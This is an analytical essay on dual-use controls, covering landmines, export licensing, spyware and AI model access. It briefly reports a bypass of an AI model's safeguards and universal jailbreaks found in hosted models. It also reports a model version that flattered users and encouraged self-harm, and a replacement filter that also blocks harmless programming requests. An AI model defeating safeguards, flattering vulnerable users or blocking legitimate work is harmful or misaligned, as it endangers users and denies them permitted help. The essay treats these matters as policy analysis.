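| Gator, antitank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| ADAM, antipersonnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM, antitank | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| All types | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The figures for the artillery-fired mines, ADAM and RAAM, are unreliable, because the contractor cannot have found 746 duds of one type if American forces fired only 432 of them. Either American forces fired more than their records show or the contractor misidentified some of the duds. Nearly all the mines reported as used were Gators, which aircraft dropped. The contractor found 1,046 Gator duds, about 90 times the number that the Pentagon's reliability rate implies for the whole war. The true failure rate could be higher than the table suggests, since aircraft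 also dropped Gators outside the sector.

The Department of Defense replied that the audit contained factual errors, and it questioned the contractor's data without providing any of its own. But its project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and thought the contractor's records thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid the contractor by the area cleared rather than the number of items found, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate. According to the US Army's own 1998 field manual, 2% to 5% of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

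The Pentagon's evidence for its position came from a proving ground, where it had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years and none remained live. But battlefield mines land on sand, slopes and vegetation, and crews sometimes drop them from the wrong height or set the fuses wrongly. The ICRC study argued that manufacturers calculate a mine's reliability from its components without accounting for the people who use it.

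A mine that fails to self-destruct may be inert because its battery has died, so the contractor's count does not refute the Pentagon's claim about deactivation. The 3.1% figure for Gator antipersonnel mines could also be consistent with Amended Protocol II, which allows up to 10% to remain after 30 days. However, the contractor's staff reported what they thought were Gators exploding by themselves more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. In 2020 Pentagon officials put the chance that one of their antipersonnel mines would still be active after its set time at six in a million (The Washington Times, 2020). The finds in Kuwait neither confirm nor rule out that figure.

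Deminers cannot tell by looking at a mine whether its battery is dead, so they have to treat every dud as live. The ICRC argued that self-destructing mines would have to be 99.6% reliable, the standard for humanitarian clearance, before people could skip a full search. Even a few mines can do great damage if nobody knows where they are. The village of Mapulenge in Mozambique, once the centre of a community of about 10,000 people, stood empty for four years because it was reputed to be mined. The clearance team had found four mines there after three months of work.

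The audit also found no evidence that the 118,000 mines had killed any enemy soldiers, destroyed any equipment or slowed anyone down, though records were poor and the mines may have had some effect. Some American commanders had been reluctant to use them in areas their own troops might have to cross.

### Why the Mine Ban Treaty made no exception

Governments dissatisfied with Amended Protocol II negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside the consensus rules of the older convention. They adopted it in Oslo in September 1997, and it came into force in March 1999. Members may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks, apart from a few mines kept for training deminers. They have ten years to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time.

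The treaty applies to any mine designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, however long the mine lasts. It does not cover mines designed for vehicles, or devices that a soldier fires by remote control after seeing the target. The negotiators therefore banned weapons that the victim sets off, and did not have to judge how well each army would fence its minefields.

The United States asked for exceptions at Oslo, including one for Korea and one for the self-destructing antipersonnel mines that it packs with antitank mines to keep enemy troops from removing the antitank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign the treaty. The ICRC's experts had already argued against exempting self-destructing mines because they are as indiscriminate as any others while active and an army can keep laying new ones throughout a long war. The experts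 also argued that because crews can scatter hundreds of these mines in seconds, they would probably use more of them and have no practical way to mark the area.

An exception for self-destructing mines would also have favoured rich countries. Only some governments could make reliable ones, and the rest would have had little reason to give up cheap mines while their wealthier neighbours kept a better version. The ICRC feared that both kinds would then multiply. This argument would apply even if the Pentagon's reliability figures were correct. The drawback of refusing the exception was that the treaty started without the United States. However, Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out, and an exception would probably not have persuaded them to join.

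### Casualties, stockpiles and use since 1999

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which helped win the treaty, has published an annual count of casualties since 1999. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) is the 27th edition. The count includes people killed or injured by all types of mine and by other explosives left over from war. Figures for years before 2024 are rounded because later editions revised some of them.

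| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | about 9,200 |
| 2013 | about 3,300 |
| 2016 | about 8,600 |
| 2020 | about 7,100 |
| 2022 | about 4,700 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Casualty totals alone do not show whether the treaty worked. Casualties fell between 1999 and 2013, but they would probably have fallen without the treaty, because long wars in Angola, Cambodia and elsewhere ended around the time it came into force. The rises after 2013 came mainly from new wars, several of them in countries that had never joined the treaty.

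The 2025 casualty total was 10% higher than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and 84% of the victims were civilians. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that at least 1,955 people died. Myanmar had the most casualties for the third year running, and Syria came second after an increase of more than 50%. Neither country belongs to the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the total. This is plainly true of Myanmar, where the civil war continues. In Syria, many of the victims were probably people returning to homes near old minefields, which Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025) cites as a cause of the rise in 2024. Casualties can therefore rise for a time when peace allows refugees to go home,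 even if nobody lays new mines.

Stockpile destruction is the easiest effect to attribute to the treaty. Members have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, which nobody can now lay, sell or steal. Some were obsolete and might never have been used, but the ICRC study described armies selling surplus mines cheaply after the Cold War, which members can no longer do.

The treaty probably also reduced use by governments. Campaigners counted as many as 15 governments using antipersonnel mines around 2001, but by 2010 they could confirm only Myanmar. Some non-members had stopped too, perhaps because of the stigma, although there were also fewer wars between states. The improvement did not last. The Financial Express (2025) reports that Russia and Myanmar have recently used the mines extensively. Ukraine, a member, has also used them, and in July 2025 it tried to suspend its obligations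 for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor (2025) considers the suspension unlawful.

Armed groups cannot join the treaty, and many make their own mines. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, according to MAG (2025). Antivehicle mines, other leftover explosives and unidentified devices caused the rest. The ICRC study predicted that home-made mines would be a smaller danger than factory-made ones, because they took more work to make and were less reliable. That prediction now looks wrong. Erik Tollefsen, who heads the ICRC's work on weapon contamination, says that people are using improvised mines faster than deminers can clear them. The treaty may still have made the problem smaller, because armed groups might have used factory-made mines as well if those had remained cheap and plentiful. There is no good estimate of the size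 of this effect.

Clearance reduces casualties whether or not anyone bans new mines. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Croatia, whose war was one of the 26 conflicts in the ICRC study, declared itself free of landmines in February 2026, 31 years after that war ended. The treaty helped by giving members deadlines, but much of the money came from the United States, which is not a member. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports that some programmes stalled when the United States froze its funding in 2025. If casualties in those places rise over the next few years, lost funding will be a more likely cause than any weakness in the ban.

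### The five countries that left

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, the first members to do so. After several other countries joined, including Lebanon, the treaty had 162 members. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The five governments argue that the military threat from Russia has grown sharply. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland said their forces needed to be free to use every necessary means to defend NATO's eastern border. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, so they believed they were giving up a weapon their likely enemy would use. Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and has too few soldiers to guard all of it. Its leaders described mines as a deterrent.

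The four defence ministers also said their countries would remain committed to humanitarian law and the protection of civilians, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, promised that Finland would use mines responsibly. All five countries still belong to Amended Protocol II, so its rules on marking, fencing and self-destruction still bind them. Estonia said in 2025 that it had no plans to stockpile or use antipersonnel mines. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they plan to start making them again, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington.

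Governments leave the treaty before a war partly because of its withdrawal rules. A member has to give six months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. This is why Ukraine could not simply withdraw. So a government that thinks it might need mines against an invasion has to leave in peacetime, even if it hopes never to use them.

Critics doubt both the need for the mines and the promises. Mark Hiznay, a longtime landmine researcher, told reporters that clearing contaminated land can take decades and enormous resources (Common Dreams, 2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) urged other governments to condemn the withdrawals loudly. Tollefsen and Evans argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that new technology and modern ways of fighting have made the mines much less useful, while the harm to civilians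 remains severe. Both work for the ICRC, which has opposed the mines since 1994.

The five countries' promises of responsible use are more credible than most because they have professional armies, would be laying mines on their own land, and would have to live with the results. The ICRC's experts identified these conditions, among others, in the India–Pakistan wars. But the five countries cannot ensure that a war with Russia would be short or that the front would stay still. Finland's defence ministry told the ICRC's researchers in 1995 that marking and mapping minefields were essential to its doctrine. According to the ICRC study, both are notoriously difficult during a fighting retreat from armoured troops, the kind of war a smaller country might well have to fight.

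If engineers lay a fenced minefield along a border before a war and have time to record every mine, it could be fairly safe for civilians. Mines that the same army scatters from artillery as it retreats through farmland would be much less safe. The five governments' promises will therefore mean more if the governments publish rules on where and when their forces may lay mines, and buy only types that deactivate themselves.

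### American policy

The United States has never joined the treaty, and its policy has often changed with the president. In 2014 the Obama administration ended the use of antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea. In 2020 the first Trump administration lifted the geographic limit for mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, as the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* describes. President Biden restored a near-global ban in 2022, then approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Supporters argued that these mines were safer because they would destroy themselves.

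On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cancelled the Biden policy in a memo from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called landmines a "force multiplier", which the ICRC study had disputed 30 years earlier. He also ordered officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days, and interim rules apply until a secretary signs it. Under these rules, regional commanders may approve the use of mines anywhere in the world "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and must then inform the secretary as soon as practicable. FCNL, which opposes the change, describes it as a return to the 2020 position.

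The interim rules still forbid long-lived mines, which Amended Protocol II allows behind a fence. Every activated mine, including those that soldiers lay by hand, must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and must have a backup that deactivates it. The memo also requires the services to keep testing the reliability of the mines in their stockpiles. Such tests are useful, but the mines in Kuwait were of a design that had done very well on the proving ground. The memo does not require an independent count of duds after a war.

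American commanders could therefore follow every rule in the memo and still leave mines that local people have to search for. The rules also may not last. The Stimson Center had already counted seven American landmine policies since 1996.

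## Export controls: whether access can be limited to careful users

A ban on landmines applies equally to disciplined and reckless armies, whereas export controls are meant to let governments treat careful and reckless buyers differently. A company can sell a dual-use item freely to some customers, needs a licence to sell it to others, and has almost no chance of getting a licence to sell it to a few. Supporters, who include most governments with advanced industries, point out that a machine tool able to cut parts for uranium centrifuges is mostly used to cut parts for cars and aircraft. Banning the tool would hurt thousands of factories, but selling it to anyone would help the few buyers who want a bomb. Licensing lets the factories buy the tool while officials keep track of who has it and can refuse the next sale if a buyer misbehaves.

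Limiting access to careful users would answer the complaint that a ban punishes them, provided that officials can identify them before anything goes wrong.

### How a dual-use licence works

A triggered spark gap is a switch that releases a strong electrical pulse at a precise moment. Hospitals use it in machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in Cape Town, ordered 200 of them from an American manufacturer, supposedly for a hospital in Soweto, though a hospital normally needs five or six.

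An American exporter first looks up its product in the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items by their technical properties and gives the reason for controlling each, such as nuclear proliferation. A chart of countries then shows whether a sale to a given destination needs a licence. Much of the list comes from agreements among supplier countries. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, agree by consensus on a list of arms and dual-use technologies, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

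The exporter must also consider the *end user*, the person or body that finally uses the item. It checks the names in the deal against official lists of restricted parties and looks for warning signs, such as an order far too large for the customer's business. Some rules depend only on the end use, so even an unlisted product needs a licence if the exporter knows it is for a missile programme. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain sales now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

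If the sale needs a licence, the exporter submits an application naming the end user and the end use, which Commerce reviews with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Some applications carry a presumption of approval, so officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Others face a presumption of denial, and officials refuse them unless the exporter makes an unusually good case. Many fall in between, and officials decide them case by case. A licence may limit the quantity or forbid resale, and American officers sometimes visit the buyer to check that the item is still there.

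An informant, rather than Karni's paperwork, alerted American agents that he planned to send the switches on to Pakistan. The manufacturer then disabled the first 66 before shipping them, agents followed them to Islamabad, and Karni went to prison. The case shows how much export controls rely on somebody knowing the real user. It also helped that the switches were physical objects that could be disabled and followed, which is rarely possible with software.

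### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the police feared losing the ability to wiretap criminals. The police had some evidence for this fear. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress that Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, had kept encrypted files on his laptop about a plot to blow up American airliners.

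Companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days using spare computers, and by 1997 a graduate student in California could break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Foreigners who typed a credit card number into the export version had very little protection.

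Officials tried to limit strong encryption to approved kinds of users, allowing it for banks in 1997 and for insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in 1998. But nearly everyone who used the internet had a good reason to want encryption, so the list of approved users kept growing. Meanwhile, the people the FBI feared most could get strong encryption without official approval. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP had been spreading across the internet since 1991. His supporters later exported its source code legally by printing it in books, which volunteers abroad scanned back into computers. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

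In January 2000 the US government let companies export encryption of any strength to non-government users in all but seven countries, after a single technical review. American firms had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. A federal appeals court had also held in 1999 that source code was protected speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case.

Export controls on encryption probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years and left much foreign traffic readable, which was what the intelligence agencies wanted. But they failed to separate dangerous users from careful ones, because a terrorist could download PGP while an ordinary shopper used whatever came with the browser. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), has cited this history as evidence that attempts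 to control software exports generally fail, which is a little too simple given the probable delay.

The policy also continued to weaken security after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them. Officials were right that strong encryption would cause harm, since police now often seize phones they cannot read. Governments accepted that harm because the benefits to everyone else were much larger.

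### Intrusion software and the people who fix it

By 2013 European companies were selling hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents. That December the Wassenaar members added "intrusion software" to their export control list, defining it as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's defences in order to extract data or run outside instructions. They controlled the products that create, deliver or command such software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, presumably so that travelling abroad with an infected laptop would not count as an illegal export.

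Security researchers objected that defenders need much of the same technology. A researcher in Germany who finds a flaw in an American product usually has to show the maker how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation could count as exporting controlled technology. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it offered no exception for this work and planned to deny licences by default for some of the most powerful tools. The proposal would also have covered a conversation between two colleagues of different nationalities in the same office. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. A licence can take weeks, but attackers may start to exploit a flaw within days.

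The Commerce Department received more than 200 comments, nearly all hostile, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted ordinary software updates and technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those who can repair it) or "cyber incident response". The United States' own version took effect in 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work, though the exception is narrower for many foreign governments.

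These exemptions judge an export by its purpose. They are open to abuse, since the sender decides whether a message counts as disclosure. The risk is tolerable because selling a surveillance system to a police force looks different from reporting a bug. The sale involves a contract, training and technical support, and usually a large payment. Officials can review hundreds of such sales a year, but they could never have reviewed every email between security researchers.

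The entry still leaves licensing decisions to the seller's own government. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015. A few months later, a hacker published the company's files, which showed Sudan and Ethiopia among its customers. Italy withdrew the licence in 2016.

### NSO Group's vetted customers

Licensing by end user should work relatively well for commercial spyware, because there are few customers and each has to sign a contract. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can secretly take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone, sometimes without the owner tapping anything. NSO says it sells only to government agencies it has vetted, and only for investigating terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry must license each export. In 2021 the company reported 60 customers in 40 countries, and said it had turned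 down more than $300 million of business on human rights grounds.

Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had been finding other kinds of targets since 2016, when somebody sent Pegasus links to Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In Mexico the targets included journalists, lawyers and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. In Spain, Citizen Lab identified 63 people connected with the Catalan independence movement who had been targeted or infected with Pegasus. NSO has disputed many such findings and says it investigates credible reports and cuts off customers who break their contracts.

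A 2019 episode allows a rough estimate of the misuse rate. The messaging company WhatsApp found that attackers had used Pegasus against about 1,400 of its users within a few weeks. Citizen Lab identified more than 100 of them, or about 7%, as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society. The true share may have been higher, since no outsider examined the other targets as closely. Even if it was only 7%, at most about 93% of uses were proper, which is below the 95% needed if a misuse does 20 times as much damage as a proper use prevents. Defenders of Pegasus could dispute the factor of 20, because a single proper use might stop a bombing.

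NSO's vetting was weak because a police force that investigates kidnappers one month can investigate a journalist the next, and its government may regard both as proper uses. Better paperwork would not fix this. The company said that it could not see whom its customers were targeting, so it would have had to rely on outsiders to report abuse. The Israeli official who approved the sale also had other interests to consider, since Israel was seeking closer relations with several of the buyers.

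In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List after concluding that foreign governments had used NSO's tools against journalists, activists and embassy workers. The listing makes it hard for NSO to buy American technology, because export license applications are presumed denied, but it does not restrict NSO's sales of Pegasus. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37 that month. In May 2025 an American jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. American investors took control of NSO later that year, and the company has lobbied to be removed from the Entity List.

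Some spyware vendors have tried to choose customers more carefully. Paragon, founded in Israel, said it sold only to democracies. In January 2025, WhatsApp told roughly 90 people that they had been targeted with Paragon's spyware, including an Italian newspaper editor and activists who helped migrants. Paragon then ended its contracts with Italy. A supplier that can cut off a customer is clearly better than one that cannot, but Paragon did so only after WhatsApp had warned the targets.

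### The 2025 rule on model weights

Until 2025, American export controls affected AI mainly through chips. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration added the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful AI models to the control list. The rule covered unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries would have been able to hold such weights in most of the world without a licence. Most other companies would have needed a licence, which would have been refused by default.

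This was a fairly conventional control, since a set of weights is a file that a company can guard and knowingly transfer. People abroad could still use a hosted model, because they receive only its answers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the rule and the accompanying chip limits "would have stifled American innovation".

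Even if the rule had survived, it would have covered only part of the danger. Just Security had warned in an article on model outputs that a foreign adversary could benefit from a model without obtaining its weights, for example by asking it for controlled technical information. The next American control on an AI model concerned this kind of access.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company thought it too dangerous for general release. It gave access first to 12 launch partners and then to about 40 more companies, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. This was licensing by end user, and Anthropic chose the users in consultation with security agencies.

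The list soon caused trouble. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The additions reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

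On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and anybody could use it. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the bypass to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

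The next day, officials told Anthropic that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

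The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Websites can usually guess which country a visitor is in, but not the visitor's citizenship. As ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* explains, a service with hundreds of millions of users cannot sort them by citizenship unless it knows who each of them is. Business customers would have had the same problem, since many had built the model into tools that their foreign employees used. Anthropic had no reliable way to check citizenship, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

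On 26 June Lutnick lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 for a named list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although the company was under no such order.

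Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to share information about attempts to defeat their safeguards.

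### The dispute over the danger

The administration argued that Fable had a dangerous capability and that the safeguards meant to block it had failed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a bypass gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the problem seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to the same report, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Officials may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to that model (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic replied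 that the White House had not mentioned this during their talks.

Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and argued that the bypass was narrow and added almost no risk. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including some of its own older ones, and reported that all could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. It warned that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

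This was an argument about marginal risk, and the tests were the best public evidence on either side. But Anthropic ran them with a great deal of money at stake, and they covered only what Amazon had reported. They could not show what a better bypass might release, and Anthropic had already said that somebody would probably find a much broader one eventually. Officials who took the company's descriptions of Mythos seriously had reason to worry. Girnus remarked that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

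The government published no technical evidence for its position. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that assesses models. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the weakness justified a recall with a few hours' notice, unless officials knew something about foreign access that they have not disclosed.

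Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. A faulty safeguard helps an American criminal as much as a foreign one, and most of the foreigners who lost access were no threat to anyone. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. The shutdown took the models away from the defenders for whom Anthropic had released Mythos, but did not affect attackers using other models.

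### The legal doubts

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal basis at least plausible but stressed that the facts were in dispute.

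The main legal question is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model on an American server has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and that a user never sees the model's weights, design or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model by training on enough of its answers (distillation). But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary compiled program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

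Past practice also counts against the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

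Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use cyberweapons. This is probably the government's best argument, and it fits the danger more closely. But Lutnick's order covered the whole model and all its answers, including harmless ones, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to make. He also applied to all foreigners a power aimed at particular countries' intelligence services.

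The procedure was also unusual. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered officials to develop a test of which models were powerful enough to need special treatment, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that they had almost certainly not finished it. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter as they review licences, and said the law did not require them to. Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access.

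No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned. The government can therefore still make this threat. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

A later Lawfare article describes a loss of trust among users abroad. It quotes the Japanese company Sakana, which was advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If many customers switch to such suppliers, the United States will be able to limit fewer users' access.

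### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

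China's draft thus exempts the kind of access that Lutnick restricted. This makes the rules much easier to follow, since a company knows when it is installing a model in a foreign data centre but seldom knows the citizenship of its website's users. But the draft does little to stop a foreign criminal from using a Chinese hosted model. The commerce ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse, but the exemptions suggest that it cares more about keeping valuable technology in China.

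### When licensing by user can work

Whether access can be limited to careful users depends most on the number of users. Suppose a provider has 200 million users and needs an hour to verify each one's identity and purpose. The checks would take 100,000 full-time workers a year. If there were only 100 organisations to check, two people could split the list, spend a week on each organisation, and finish within a year. This is why Mythos 5 could return to trusted partners while Fable 5 was still offline, and why the exemptions for banks and insurers did not solve the problem of encryption.

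Quick automated checks on a large population are no substitute for careful vetting. Suppose that one user in 10,000 intends harm, and that a check catches 90% of those people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 of the 100 attackers, along with about 10,000 innocent people. A provider could reasonably use such a check to decide whom to look at more closely, but not whom to ban.

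Controlling particular uses makes more sense for a mass product. The Wassenaar members did this when they exempted the reporting of flaws, and Anthropic does it by filtering requests to Fable 5 while giving vetted defenders a less restricted version. Anthropic's approach works only as well as its filters, which also block some requests from honest programmers.

Limiting access to a few customers does not ensure careful use either, as NSO's 60 customers showed. Whoever approves the users has to want to prevent the harm in question, and somebody has to be able to see what the users do and stop them. The provider of a hosted model can see and stop misuse within minutes, unlike the maker of a machine tool. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. But a provider has a commercial interest in keeping its customers, and a government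 may be friendly with some of those customers or hostile to some of its suppliers. Published criteria and an outside check on both the provider and the government would make their decisions easier to trust.

Finally, limiting access works only if the people whom officials refuse have no easy substitute. Encryption controls could no longer stop determined criminals once anyone could download PGP, and restricting one company's AI model achieves little if eight other models can do the same thing. A leading model's advantage may last only months, but that might be long enough for defenders to repair their most important systems. This is a good reason to give defenders access first and to reconsider the restriction as rivals catch up.

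Licensing cannot limit access to careful users once a developer publishes a model's weights, because no user then needs a licence. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

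## Open-weight AI models: the arguments over release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. That August the company released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and if outsiders had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could not have taken it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the two cases to explain why open models are harder to manage, and reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from one website.

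Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use or withdraw access, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Websites can stop offering the file, but copies remain on other people's computers. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked within about a week. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people later used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Repairs are also less effective, because users must choose to install a corrected version, and an attacker will keep the old one.

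A developer that withholds a model's weights can reverse that decision later, but one that publishes them cannot take them back. According to RedMonk (2026), OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, partly for fear that it would flood the internet with spam, and published the weights nine months later.

Hosted models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The providers can fix those weaknesses for everyone, but a fair comparison with open models should still assume that a hosted model's safeguards sometimes fail.

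### Each side borrows the other's argument

In the disputes over bomblets and landmines, defenders said that careful armies could use the weapons safely, and critics pointed to the weapons' record in use. In the debate over open-weight models, the roles are often reversed. Many supporters of release say that capable open models have been available for years without a catastrophe, while many who want restrictions point to what the next model might enable, such as an engineered pandemic.

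People are choosing the argument that the evidence currently supports, which is natural but can be inconsistent. Anyone who thought the M85's record in Lebanon mattered more than its test results should also give some weight to a good record. People who want evidence of harm before restricting open models should be willing to act on that evidence when it exists.

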